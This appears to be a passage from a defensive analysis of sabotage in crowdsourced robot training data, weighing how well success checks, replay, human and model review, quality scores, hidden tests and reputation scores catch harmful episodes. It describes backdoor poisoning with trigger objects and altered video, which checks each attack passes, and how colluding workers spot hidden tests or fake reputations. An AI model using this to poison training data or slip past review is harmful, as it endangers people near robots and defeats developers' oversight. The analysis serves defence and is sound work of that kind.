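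| Gold standard prey | Answered well but missed a test question | Works competently but fails a hidden test task |
| Ineligible worker | Ignored the entry requirements | Records without the required training or equipment |

Fast deceivers and rule breakers made up more than 70 percent of the 665, and smart deceivers about 13 percent. Even among those who passed the test questions but gave imperfect answers, over a fifth were smart deceivers.

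Gadiraju and colleagues define a malicious worker broadly, as anyone whose ulterior motives depart from what the employer asked for. They mention sabotage as one such motive, but none of their five types of worker is a saboteur. They warn that no one can tell from the answers alone what a worker intended. Their results are good evidence that many people cut corners on a 20-cent survey, but they don't measure how many would spoil it on purpose.

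*The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises an Inc. magazine investigation that found similar behaviour at Scale AI, a major AI vendor that now also produces robot data. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors to a Scale project that helped train Google's AI submitted gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT, and many got paid anyway. Some whom Scale caught used a VPN to hide their location and return, and the trade in verified accounts offers another way back in. A former manager recalled receiving 800 spammers in one batch. Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before the work reached customers. Nothing in the summary suggests that the spammers wanted to damage Google's models.

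Robot-data work gives people similar reasons to cut corners. For *在家上班，我的老板是机器人* (2026), published on 钛媒体, a reporter recorded chores at home for ten days and earned less than 1,000 yuan ($150), or under 20 yuan ($3) an hour. The employer paid by the valid minute, and three valid hours took at least six hours of work. The reporter also had to buy some props, such as stickers and children's paints. In 钛媒体's *我每天做8小时家务，给机器人当燃料*, another reporter tried out at a company that paid a 50-yuan ($7) bonus for 18,000 valid seconds in a day. Faulty equipment took up nearly half of the eight-hour shift, so even a perfect worker would have missed the target.

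Baobian lists staged scenes among the common faults of crowdsourced robot data, along with irregular movements and hands that leave the picture. It says that less than 30 percent of such data is usable across the industry. Most of these faults could be honest mistakes, and the buyers largely decide what counts as usable, so the share rejected doesn't measure cheating.

### Selling the same hour twice

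Some contributors do the work properly and then get paid for it more than once. Lao Tai told Caijing that anyone in the chain can copy the recordings before delivery. To stop this, he developed a headband that uploads footage directly and keeps nothing on the device. Collection teams responded by placing a GoPro beside the buyer's camera and keeping the second recording. The simplest method was to strap two phones together with a rubber band. Some teams had collectors wear several companies' equipment at once, but the headbands were too heavy and the cameras filmed each other.

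Low prices also suggest copying. Some sellers offer data for 3 to 5 yuan an hour, while Lao Tai pays shopkeepers in small towns at least 30 to 35 yuan ($4–5) an hour just to record their work. He attributes most of these offers to long subcontracting chains or to data that someone kept and resold. He also says that some sellers offer blurry open-source data from abroad to inexperienced buyers. Robot makers now use software to check new batches for duplicates of data they already own.

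Lao Tai is one anonymous source, and cheap rivals are bad for his business. But he is more believable than someone who accused only others, because he also admitted taking part in a sham deal worth several million yuan. His company and a robot company signed contracts for data and hardware that neither delivered.

A second copy of a good recording does no harm to a robot's training, but resale could spread a poisoned episode to developers who never dealt with the saboteur or the original vendor. Contracts usually forbid resale, though Lao Tai finds the ban hard to enforce: "You sell it once, he can sell it five times."

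### Grievance and protest

The closest precedent for an attack motivated by a grudge comes from inside an AI company. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sued a former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), alleging that he deliberately attacked the infrastructure it used to train a large language model (Insurance Journal, 2024). The company said he tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources, and that it dismissed him in August (TechNode, 2024). ByteDance said the tampering disrupted a research project but no official projects. It also rejected rumours of damage in the millions of dollars involving thousands of graphics processors, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*.

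These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. If true, they show that a person involved in training a model may damage it out of resentment. They are weaker evidence of what a contributor could do, because the intern allegedly changed code, which gave him powers closer to a trainer's than to an operator's. A developer that buys data through five middlemen also might not know whom to sue, as ByteDance did.

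Some contributors have grievances. Shoba Kirubakaran, 40, packs aprons for $90 a month in a textile factory in Karur, southern India. Her employer had told her three times to wear a GoPro at work. She didn't know the footage would help train robots to do her job until a journalist told her, according to NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026). "I only know how to do this job," she said. Futurism reported a similar complaint from office workers in China, whose bosses have told them to document how they work so that AI agents can take over some of their tasks.

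None of this amounts to sabotage. Kirubakaran could hardly have spoiled the recordings in protest while she didn't know what they were for. Li Chenchen, a laid-off IT worker who tried out for robot-data collection in Beijing, knew what the work was for, and told the 钛媒体 reporter that robots would do all the work in future and people like her would have to look for new jobs again. But she had lost her savings and owed tens of thousands of yuan, and when the sensor glove didn't fit her short little finger, she begged the team leader to let her try again. People who need the money that badly have a strong reason to record what the reviewers want, whatever they think of the robots.

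Protesters would probably do deliberately clumsy work. That needs no trigger and no later access to the robot, and they could pass it off as carelessness. One protester would have little effect on a large dataset. A coordinated group could do more damage, but reviewers would also have more chances to notice. Some people might misbehave just for fun, especially where a robot is open to the public. Both protest and mischief remain conjecture for robot training data.

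### Payment from a competitor or a state

An outsider who wants a backdoor in somebody else's robot could pay a contributor to put it there. The nearest evidence on whether contributors would agree comes from *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2015), which used one crowd job to hire workers to attack another. About a third were willing to hand over potentially sensitive information from the second job, and higher pay doubled that share.

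A substantial minority of crowd workers will betray one employer for another's money, and the size of the bribe affects how many do. But passing on information is easier than recording a harmful demonstration, because the worker doesn't have to perform anything that a reviewer might reject, and may not think of it as doing damage. A robot operator who took such a bribe would risk losing steady work, and so might demand more money.

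Gadiraju and colleagues cite earlier research on websites that exist only to organise crowds of paid workers for malicious tasks. Someone who wanted to corrupt robot data might use a similar site to bribe operators. But the operators would need instructions about what to record, and a buyer with the money and expertise to provide them might do better to approach a vendor, who can alter the files directly. There is no public evidence that a competitor or a state has paid anyone to record bad data or alter files.

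### Traces of carelessness, cheating and sabotage

Gadiraju and colleagues scored each worker's "maliciousness" from *n* open-ended answers, giving an acceptable answer *A* = 1 and an unacceptable one *A* = 0:

*M* = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ *Aᵢ*

Scores run from 0, when all of a worker's answers are acceptable, to 1, when none are. Fast deceivers had the highest average score and finished soonest. Smart deceivers also scored high but took longer, presumably because avoiding the checks takes care. Unacceptable answers were more common on questions that took more effort to answer well, such as describing an earlier job rather than giving its title. Most workers who began with an acceptable answer and later gave an unacceptable one had done so by the fourth question.

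The same score would make a competent saboteur look like an excellent worker. In the first RoboTurk collection, about 31 percent of demonstrations failed the success check, so the contractors' overall score was about 0.31 if a failed demonstration counts as unacceptable. A saboteur who recorded 200 good episodes and three harmful ones would score at most 3/203, or about 0.015, and would score zero if the harmful episodes also passed the check.

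The traces should therefore differ in kind. The saboteur's column below is inferred from the attack experiments, since there is no confirmed case to study.

| Trace | Careless contributor | Cheat | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the faults occur | Scattered, or wherever a habit shows up | Mostly where good work takes effort | Around one chosen object, pose or phrase |
| Share of faulty episodes | Varies with skill and tiredness | Often high, unless the cheat studies the checks | Low for a backdoor, high for general damage |
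| Time spent | Normal | Short, or longer when dodging checks | Normal or longer |
| Repetition | Personal habits | Copied or nearly identical clips | The same harmful action whenever the cue is present |

A duplicate check or a minimum time per episode would therefore catch many cheats but few saboteurs. Saboteurs may also adapt. *Man vs. Machine* (2014), a study of software for detecting malicious crowd work, warns that attackers can change their behaviour to avoid detection or corrupt the data the detector learns from.

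Even a pattern typical of sabotage would not prove intent. The collectors who blew on their tea produced a fault tied to one kind of object, repeated it consistently and put real effort into their recordings. They could be mistaken for saboteurs on every row of the table except the share of faulty episodes, which nobody reported.

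## Can inspecting the demonstrations find the harmful ones?

A robot demonstration has no single right answer to check it against, whereas a photograph label usually does. Two people can fold a towel properly along different paths, at different speeds and with different grips. Honest teleoperators also move slowly and overcorrect, so an odd movement is weak evidence of bad intent. An operator can also complete a task in a harmful way, for instance by swinging a knife past somebody's hand on the way to the chopping board.

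Developers have several checks to choose from, but all of them test for something narrower than harm.

### Success checks

A success check removes a lot of bad data with little effort. It rejected almost a third of the first RoboTurk collection. But the result usually depends on how an episode ends, and a robot can reach the right end by a dangerous route. *SafeCasa* (2026), a dataset on the physical safety of household robots, includes examples that count as successes even though the robot drops an object that happens to land in the target area, or hits something on the way to putting the object in the right place.

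*SafeStage* (2026) tests safety before, during and after a task. About 71 percent of the runs in which a robot completed its task involved a safety violation, and adding a general safety reminder to the instruction lowered that only to 70 percent. These tasks come with safety requirements, so the rate is probably much higher than for ordinary chores. *SafeManip* (2026) found violations in 29 to 42 percent of all runs on one set of simulated household tasks, and in 3 to 27 percent on LIBERO. At each moment when a safety rule applied, failed runs were about 1.7 to 7 times as risky as successful ones, so rejecting failures removes some dangerous behaviour. These studies measured trained robots rather than human demonstrators, who are presumably more careful. The results are good evidence that success doesn't imply safety, but they don't establish how often human demonstrations are unsafe.

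A saboteur can complete every assigned task while repeating the same harmful habit, and every episode would still pass the success check.

### File checks and replay

*PUPPET* (2026), which describes a platform for remote teleoperation, states that there is no established standard for validating teleoperated data. The platform uses its designers' own rules, which flag a recording for review if, for example, more than half of a required data stream is missing or the timestamps jump by more than a second. *SteerUMI* (2026), a system for handheld grippers, has a longer list. It rejects black frames, long runs of identical images, timestamps out of order, and sustained abnormal speed or jerkiness. It also checks that the movement in the video is synchronized with the tracked hand movement. Both sets of rules are designed to catch recording faults rather than bad intent.

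Inspection would catch some sabotage. Bühler and Schutera made each of their three poisoned episodes by repeating one still image for the whole 15 seconds and setting every action to the same joint position. A rule against repeated images would reject all three. A list of the distinct instructions in the dataset might also expose them, because a made-up command word would stand out. Bühler and Schutera leave open how few poisoned episodes an auditor could still detect, particularly as datasets grow larger and more varied.

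Replay is a stricter test of the file. In *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026), which rebuilds real robot scenes in simulation, a software agent resets the scene, resends the saved commands and checks that they lead to the same outcome. If a vendor edited the actions after recording, the replayed robot would probably not do what the video shows. Replay is much more work on a real robot, because somebody has to put every object back where it was.

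Replaying a demonstration only establishes that the file accurately records what the robot did, which is also true when an operator misbehaves at the controls. The harmful demonstrations that Huang and colleagues used had passed a success check, a replay of their actions, and a comparison of images with actions. They were accurate recordings of a robot competently doing the wrong task, and they would have failed a comparison with the instruction. *AIRoA MoMa* (2026), which describes data collection with a fleet of mobile robots, includes an automated check for mismatches between demonstration and instruction.

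### People watching video

For *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), a large dataset of demonstrations on two-armed robots, staff checked a random subset of episodes each day, then reviewed the videos against twelve criteria and discarded or re-recorded the bad episodes. The criteria include unintended contact and irregular motion, so the review covers how the robot did the task as well as whether it finished. The team designed the review to catch errors by tired or distracted operators.

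Human review can be quick. Experts took about 15 seconds per episode in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026), a study of feedback for operators. At that speed, one person could review 10,000 episodes in about 42 hours. The experts were better than software at subtle visual judgements. For example, they could object to the way an operator had carried out a handover even though the object changed hands. Software was better at finding faults in the robot's data streams.

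Who reviews the demonstrations also matters. *HandsOn* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands, describes a procedure in which nobody reviews their own data and a third person settles disagreements. Reviewers check a random sample of about 20 percent of each batch, and all of the first batch for a new task. Other reviewers then recheck 5 to 10 percent of the accepted episodes without knowing the earlier verdict. These checks protect against bad operators and against lazy or bribed reviewers. They would not protect a developer whose vendor employs the operators and all the reviewers, so the developer has to review some episodes itself.

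### Vision-language models as reviewers

A vision-language model can watch every episode. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, asking whether each had succeeded. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. On fine assembly work, where success depends on whether two parts made contact, no model exceeded 0.60. The models tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous, which makes a saboteur harder to catch.

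In two of the sources, a person driving the arm made mistakes on purpose. The second-best model, Gemma 4, scored 0.75 on one source and 0.95 on the other. A third source contained recordings edited so that the robot acted on the wrong object or left it in the wrong place. These recordings are the closest match to a crude backdoor episode, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.79 on them. Nobody was trying to fool the model in any of these cases.

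Newer models do better on familiar material. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge that counts doing the wrong task as a failure, partly using episodes paired with the wrong instruction. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2 percent on a robot type it had seen in training, against 93.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which saw fewer images. The judge's balanced accuracy fell to 78.2 percent on robots and laboratories new to it. Chen also had one person label 200 clips from public collections, and that person couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded in 65 of them, so no judge should give those clips a confident verdict.

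Computing time costs about $0.19 per 1,000 episodes, so the main expense is following up false alarms. Suppose 10 episodes in 1,000 show the wrong task, the other 990 are good, and the automatic judge classifies both kinds correctly 95 percent of the time. It would flag nine or ten of the bad episodes and about 50 good ones. A person could watch all 60 in 15 minutes. At 78 percent accuracy, the judge would flag about eight bad episodes and 218 good ones, which would still take less than an hour to watch. Having an automatic judge flag wrong-task episodes for a person to check therefore looks practical. The judge would also flag honest failures, but a developer usually wants to find those anyway.

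Inspection is less likely to find unsafe habits. Chen's judge checks only whether the robot completed the instruction, using ten frames per episode from the main camera. In a 30-second episode, the frames are more than three seconds apart, so a brief dangerous movement could fall between two of them.

### Automatic quality scores

Many developers also want to rank the episodes that passed. One of the more principled scores is DemInf, which Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*. It rewards data in which the robot's actions are varied overall but predictable from the situation. Mutual information expresses both wishes in one quantity:

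*I*(*S*; *A*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *S*)

Here *H*(*A*) measures how varied the actions are, and *H*(*A* | *S*) measures how uncertain the action remains once the state is known.

To estimate this from a small dataset, DemInf first uses neural networks to compress each state, and each action or short run of actions, into a few numbers, so that similar ones lie close together. For each moment in the data it then finds the distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour, counting two moments as close only if both their states and their actions are close. Next it counts how many moments lie within that distance when it compares states alone, *n*(state), and actions alone, *n*(action). Leaving out constants, the moment's score is

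−ψ(*n*(state) + 1) − ψ(*n*(action) + 1)

where ψ, the digamma function, grows roughly like a logarithm. An episode's score is the average over its moments, and the developer drops the lowest-scoring episodes.

Suppose nearly every operator closes the gripper once it is around a cup's handle. An operator who does the same has close neighbours in both state and action, so the distance to them is short, few other states fall within it, and the score is high. If an operator opens the gripper there instead, the nearest matches are much further away. Many moments with similar states but different actions fall within that larger distance, so the score drops.

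Hejna and colleagues tested DemInf on demonstrations by operators of differing skill, on crowdsourced recordings by novices, and on two tasks with a real arm. In simulation, policies trained on the filtered data did more than 10 percent better at moving a can between bins than policies trained on all the data. The researchers recorded 140 episodes with the real arm, and in half of them the operator made an intentional mistake, such as dropping an object, taking a long detour or moving jerkily. On the dish-rack task, DemInf separated good episodes from bad ones as well as the human labels did. On the pen-in-cup task, a policy trained on all the episodes did slightly better than one trained on the half that DemInf kept.

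The method has been tested on deliberate mistakes, but hardly on sabotage. Half of the episodes were bad, rather than one in a hundred, and nobody tried to hide the mistakes. The bad episodes were also longer than the good ones, which made them easier to find. DemInf assumes that every demonstration succeeds, and it can score pauses highly because a robot that stands still is very predictable. Bühler and Schutera's frozen episodes might therefore score rather well. Hejna and colleagues recommend removing failures and pauses before using DemInf.

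*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) comes closest to testing for harmful behaviour. Bedi inserted known defects into 40 percent of the demonstrations of a simple simulated pick-and-place task. Some were subtle disturbances such as tremor or noise. In a separate experiment, the gripper opened too early and dropped the object on the way to the goal. Bedi tested seven scores, not including DemInf, and the table below shows four of them. Detection is the probability that a score ranks a random clean episode above a random defective one, so 0.50 is chance. The last column shows how often a policy succeeded after training on the demonstrations each score kept.

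| Score | Detection, subtle disturbances | Detection, early release | Policy success, early release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, including the robot's path | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48% |
| Agreement with the average path | 0.53 | 0.76 | 37% |
| Unusual action statistics | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27% |
| No filtering | – | – | 36% |
| Perfect filtering | – | – | 63% |

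Smoothness ranked the defective episodes above the clean ones, because letting go of an object at the wrong moment can be a smooth movement. Even the best score recovered less than half of the lost performance. The success figures rest on three training runs each, so the small differences mean little. Bedi also chose the early release partly because it would be hard to detect from actions alone. An ordinary success check would probably have rejected those episodes, because the object never reached the goal in the gripper. A saboteur who completes the task with a harmful habit would pass that check, and the scores would then be the next chance to catch the bad episodes.

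Scores that rate demonstrations have trouble even with honest variation in skill. In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several scores on successful demonstrations from six operators per task, and no filtered dataset gave a significantly better policy than the full one. One score meant to measure smoothness ranked episodes almost exactly by length, and would give the same result if the robot's positions were shuffled into random order. Another, designed to favour variety, chose 75 episodes, 51 from the least skilled operators and two from the most skilled. The resulting policy succeeded 42 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 62 percent for policies trained on random selections of the same size. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) recommends cutting all episodes to a common length before scoring them, and judging a score by the policy it produces.

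Other methods need some data that the developer already trusts. In *RoboDrop* (2026), the researchers hand-checked ten episodes per task for success, correct procedure and unintended collisions, then used them as a reference for judging the rest. A saboteur can't easily influence a reference that someone else recorded. However, the paper's real-robot test involved non-experts rather than saboteurs. The same is true of *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which estimates each episode's influence on the trained policy and was built for human error and uneven skill.

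### Harm a reviewer can see

Rathbun and colleagues call attacks that put dangerous movements directly into a dataset "trivial to detect via inspection". That seems right for the crudest of these attacks. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while a robot is running, shows a real example of the GoBA attack. The robot is told to put a carrot in a pot, but an eggplant on the table triggers it to pick up a knife and move it to the middle of the workspace. Anyone who reads the instruction and watches the video can see that something is wrong.

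The table below sorts harmful episodes by what a check could detect. It is inferred from how the checks work, since none of these studies ran all the checks against all the attacks.

| Harmful episode | Checks it would probably fail | Checks it would probably pass |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen image with a constant action | Repeated images, success, human review | Some quality scores |
| Actions edited after recording, video untouched | Replay, comparison of motion with video | Human review of the video alone |
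| The wrong task, done well | Success against the instruction, human review | File checks, replay |
| The right task, with an unsafe habit | Human review, if the criteria cover the habit | Success, file checks, replay |
| The right task, with a coloured patch added to the images | Human review, if the patch is noticeable | Every check of behaviour |
| The right task, with imperceptibly altered video | None | All |

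The last two rows correspond to the attacks by Kalra and colleagues and by Rathbun and colleagues. The recorded behaviour is faultless in both, so judging it can't expose either attack.

Review therefore limits what a saboteur can teach the robot, but doesn't stop sabotage altogether. If reviewers carefully compare each episode with its instruction, an operator can't submit one undetected in which the robot carries a knife when it should be moving a carrot. The operator would have to hide the harm inside a successful episode, for instance by always passing the knife too close to the edge of the table. No published attack described here tested that kind of backdoor, so it is unclear how well a robot would learn it. A vendor that can alter images has better options than an operator who can't.

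### How many episodes to review

All this assumes that somebody looks at the episode. Suppose reviewers see a random fraction *f* of the data and recognise a bad episode with probability *d* when they see one. Each bad episode then has a chance *fd* of detection and 1 − *fd* of escaping. If a saboteur records *k* bad episodes and each escapes independently, the chance of catching at least one is

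1 − (1 − *fd*)^*k*

With *f* = 5 percent and *d* = 0.5, each bad episode has a 97.5 percent chance of going undetected. The chance of catching at least one is 22 percent if there are ten bad episodes and 92 percent if there are a hundred.

| Share reviewed (*f*) | Chance of recognition (*d*) | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 7% | 22% | 92% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 27% | 65% | over 99% |
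| 100% | 0.5 | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 100% | 0.05 | 14% | 40% | 99% |

Reviewing 5 percent of the episodes will usually catch a contributor who submits a hundred staged clips, but it will probably miss a backdoor that needs only three to ten episodes. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of ten bad episodes, reviewers who recognize half of the bad episodes they watch (*d* = 0.5) would have to watch just over half of the dataset. At the same *d*, the 20 percent sample in *HandsOn* would miss all three of three bad episodes almost three times out of four.

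The values of *d* are guesses, because none of these projects measured how often reviewers recognise deliberate sabotage. For the carrot and the knife, *d* must be close to 1 if the reviewer reads the instruction. For imperceptibly altered video it is 0, so reviewing more samples doesn't help. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because a saboteur would probably repeat one trick, and a reviewer who misses it once is likely to miss it again.

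Developers can also choose whose episodes to review. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 episodes, 20 people recorded 450 each, 50 people recorded 20 each, and reviewers have time to watch 500. A uniform sample would include, on average, one episode from each small contributor and would miss more than a third of them entirely. If a small contributor recorded ten bad episodes, the chance of catching any would be the same 22 percent as before. If reviewers instead watch five episodes from everyone, which takes 350 reviews, and divide the other 150 among the large contributors, they will watch 12 or 13 from each large contributor. The chance of catching the small contributor with ten bad episodes rises to about three in four. For a large contributor with ten bad episodes among 450, it falls from 22 to 13 percent.

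Reviewing a minimum number of episodes from each contributor is probably worth the effort for newcomers and for anyone who supplied most of the data for a particular object or task, since a few of their episodes can matter a great deal. It also makes spreading the work over several accounts less useful to a saboteur, because episodes from every account get reviewed. But the developer has to know who recorded each episode, and one who buys data through a long chain of subcontractors may not.

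The response to the first detection matters as much as the sampling rate. If a reviewer finds one of ten bad episodes and the developer deletes only that one, nine remain, and three were enough to disable the robot in Bühler and Schutera's experiment. Reviewing everything else from that contributor with *d* = 0.5 would still leave four or five. It is safer to hold back all of the contributor's episodes at once, including any accepted earlier, and look for an object, starting pose or phrase that the bad episode shares with others. Reviewers who know what to look for should recognise far more than half of the bad episodes. They can then search for the same combination in other people's episodes, beginning with those from the same site or vendor.

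Most first detections will turn out to be honest mistakes, like those of the collectors who blew on their tea, so the developer should hold the episodes back rather than delete them. The robot shouldn't learn from them in the meantime, whether or not anyone meant harm. If a model has already trained on the episodes, the developer also has to test it with the suspected trigger present or retrain it without those episodes.

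## Do entry tests, hidden test tasks and reputation stop a patient adversary?

Reviewing every episode takes time, so developers want to know which contributors they can watch less closely. Crowdsourcing platforms use entry tests, hidden test tasks and reputation scores to decide this. These tools mostly screen out people who can't do the work or don't want to. A patient saboteur can do the work well and will keep doing so for as long as it serves their purpose.

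### Entry tests

A requester (the customer on a crowdsourcing platform) may test workers on sample tasks with known answers before letting them start. Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Brexit Means Brexit*, paying Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to label Reddit posts as for Brexit, against it or neither. Their unpaid test had ten posts. Of the 47 workers who took it, 11 reached the required score of 80 percent, and the job stalled with only 20 of its 1,600 tasks done. A version that also required a better track record produced no finished work, so the researchers dropped the test. Robot-data firms that need hundreds of operators have the same reason to keep their entry tests easy.

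Even a demanding entry test measures only skill. Suppose 1,000 people apply to operate robots, two of them are saboteurs, and the test passes both saboteurs and half of everyone else. The proportion of saboteurs doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4 percent. The test is still worth having, because clumsy demonstrations are a far more common problem, but it offers no protection against a saboteur who has practised. Workers who have passed also have no further reason to answer correctly, as Qiu, Squicciarini and colleagues (2018) point out in *CrowdEval*.

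### Hidden test tasks

A hidden test task, or gold question, is a task with a known correct outcome that the requester mixes unannounced into ordinary work. By default, the labelling platform Figure Eight gave workers a quiz of ten gold questions, then pages of ten tasks with one hidden test on each. To count as trusted, workers had to answer at least four tests and get 70 percent right.

Good test questions are expensive to write, so requesters write few and reuse them. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) shows how colluding workers could exploit this reuse. In the attack it describes, the workers' browsers anonymously report which questions have appeared, and a shared server identifies those that appear unusually often. The browsers then mark these questions as probable tests.

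One of their examples has 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 hidden tests, with three workers answering each ordinary question. If every worker takes the quiz and does one page, the job needs about 667 workers, and each sees 11 tests. By the end, the average test has appeared 73 times and each ordinary question three times. If every worker does nine pages, the job needs only about 74 workers and the average test appears 14 times, which is still noticeably more often than an ordinary question.

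Checco and colleagues replayed the logs of two jobs in which workers had labelled political sentences, simulating cheats who answered the marked questions as before and guessed at the rest. Average accuracy on the tests stayed above 70 percent, so the typical cheat would have kept the job. On one job, when tests were scarce or few workers answered each question, the cheats eventually needed only a fifth of the normal time. On the other, they needed about half the normal time.

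These simulations assumed that all the workers colluded. If only one in ten did, the time saved would be negligible, so the attack is less worrying in an open marketplace, where workers are strangers. The attack would work much better for a dishonest vendor, which employs all the operators and can ask them what they saw.

The group also ran a live experiment with 244 workers. When the browser correctly flagged every test question, average accuracy per page rose from 79 to 87 percent, and the workers didn't neglect the other questions. But they knew that the requester had supplied the flags and had no wish to do harm. A saboteur with the same information could do the tests perfectly and spoil other tasks.

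The obvious countermeasures did not help much. In simulation, always serving the test that workers had seen least often made no significant difference. Raising the share of tests from 4.4 to 12.4 percent would have added an estimated 54 percent to the cost of the job. Checco and colleagues also suggested generating new tests that look different each time, but did not try it. *Deep Bayesian Trust* (2018) proposes giving tests to only a few workers and judging the rest against those workers' answers, so that fewer people see the tests. That works only if two people's answers to the same task are comparable, which is doubtful in teleoperation, where two people may fold the same towel in different ways.

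### Staging a hidden test for a robot

A hidden test for a robot operator might be a full glass near the edge of the table, where the towel has to go. A safe operator would move the glass first or fold the towel well away from it. The developer knows in advance what to look for, so a reviewer is much less likely to miss a bad result than in an ordinary episode.

These scenes are hard to produce in large numbers. A requester can reword a written question in seconds, but somebody has to find the glass, fill it, put it in the right place and clear it away afterwards. At five minutes per scene, turning 5 percent of 10,000 episodes into tests would take about 42 hours of staff time. If an episode lasts 30 seconds, that is half the time needed to record the whole dataset. Reusing 20 scenes would save some planning, but each would appear 25 times, and operators who talk during breaks would soon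 know them all.

Operators might be able to spot tests without comparing notes. On Figure Eight, the tests stood out because they appeared too often. Ordinary robot scenes repeat hundreds of times, so an operator could spot a test because it was unusual. Developers could hide the tests better by putting glasses and knives into plenty of ordinary scenes, which might also help the robot learn to work around them. Simulated scenes are easy to vary, but an operator who normally steers a real arm would notice the switch to simulation. Developers can't stage scenes for people who film chores in their own homes and can only choose what to ask for. If a vendor sets up the scenes, the vendor knows which ones are tests.

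A saboteur building a backdoor may also pass without recognising any test. If they make the harmful movement only next to a green mug, they will behave normally in a test with a glass and no mug. The developer doesn't know about the mug, so the best chance of catching them is to draw tests at random from the same scenes and objects as the ordinary work. Suppose 5 percent of the scenes containing the mug are tests, and a reviewer always recognises harm in a test. A saboteur who records ten harmful episodes then has a 40 percent chance of getting caught, compared with 22 percent in the earlier example, where reviewers watched 5 percent of ordinary episodes. With three harmful episodes, the chance is 14 percent.

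### Reputation scores

A reputation score summarises how requesters rated a worker's past tasks, and requesters can set a minimum. Rizoiu and colleagues admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 98 percent and at least 1,000 completed tasks. Eight workers labelled each post. In small trials, the share of labels that matched the majority rose from 0.716 under a looser requirement to 0.748 under this one.

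With the other settings also tuned, agreement in the trials reached 0.798, but in the first two full batches, of 1,000 posts each, it was only 0.746 and 0.710. The researchers checked the labels and found that a few prolific workers weren't reading the posts. Some labelled at random, and others followed a fixed pattern to save effort. All had met the 98 percent requirement. Rizoiu and colleagues blame this on requesters who avoid rejecting bad work because workers may retaliate with bad reviews. They didn't test that explanation, but it is plausible, since a requester gains little from rejecting a 10-cent task and risks putting off good workers.

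They then calculated how often each worker's labels matched the majority of the other seven. They removed the work of anyone below 0.25 and had others redo it, which raised agreement in the two batches to 0.866 and 0.908. For later batches they admitted only workers with at least 20 earlier labels and a score of at least 0.5. Removing people who disagree with the majority is bound to raise agreement, which explains some of the improvement, but the gains are large and the inspection had found workers who were cheating.

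But the thresholds would miss some simple cheats. Someone who picks one of three labels at random matches the majority about a third of the time, so they would usually pass the 0.25 cut-off but not the 0.5 one. About 78 percent of the posts in the final dataset were labelled "neither", so a worker who chose "neither" every time without reading would score about 0.78 and pass both.

A robot-data company could build a similar score from the share of a contributor's episodes that reviewers accept. But harmful episodes that reviewers failed to notice would raise the saboteur's score. A vendor that reports its own operators' scores could also make them up. *An Analytic Approach to People Evaluation in Crowdsourcing Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Ignjatovic and colleagues, 2012) describes how a worker can fake their own score by opening a requester account, posting tasks, completing them and approving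 the results.

### Earning trust and then abusing it

Even when reviewers catch harmful episodes, a contributor with a long good record can keep a high acceptance rate. The saboteur from the earlier example would still have a rate of 98.5 percent after 200 good episodes followed by three rejected ones, which is high enough to meet the Reddit study's approval threshold.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues give more weight to recent ratings, because trustworthiness can change, and to ratings from more valuable tasks, so that someone can't build a reputation entirely on trivial work. For recency they use a half-life, as with radioactive decay. After *t* periods a rating counts half as much:

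weight = 2^(−age/*t*)

The table applies this to the example above, with a half-life of one month.

| Contributor's record | Simple acceptance rate | Rate with recent work weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 200 good episodes | 100% | 100% |
| Three months later, three rejected episodes | 98.5% | 89% |
| Another three months later, 50 new good episodes | 98.8% | 99.3% |

Weighting makes the score react quickly, so a saboteur can also restore it quickly. The developer should probably keep a permanent record of confirmed sabotage, separate from the average.

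Delayed trust means newcomers must do a certain amount of good work before the developer relies on them. The Reddit study's minimum of 20 labels is a mild version. The researchers used it on real workers but had no comparison group, and the cheats they had found were in a hurry. Twenty robot episodes of 30 seconds each take only ten minutes, so a useful waiting period would have to be much longer. Waiting is a burden to a cheat, who wants money for little effort, but a saboteur earns the normal wage in the meantime. Delayed trust may still deter people who act on a sudden grievance, and it gives reviewers more time to learn what a contributor's normal work looks like.

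Random testing throughout a worker's time on the job addresses late defection more directly. Qiu and colleagues tested a version of this with CrowdEval, a system that combines hidden tests with comparisons between workers and uses more tests when it estimates that more workers are bad. They collected 10,947 answers from 267 Mechanical Turk workers, who judged whether web addresses belonged to reliable news sites. About 20 percent of the workers had instructions to behave maliciously in the first 12 rounds, and about 50 percent in the remaining 13. In simulations using these answers, CrowdEval used fewer tests than a system that made 30 percent of all tasks hidden tests, and its error in estimating workers' reliability was 59 percent lower.

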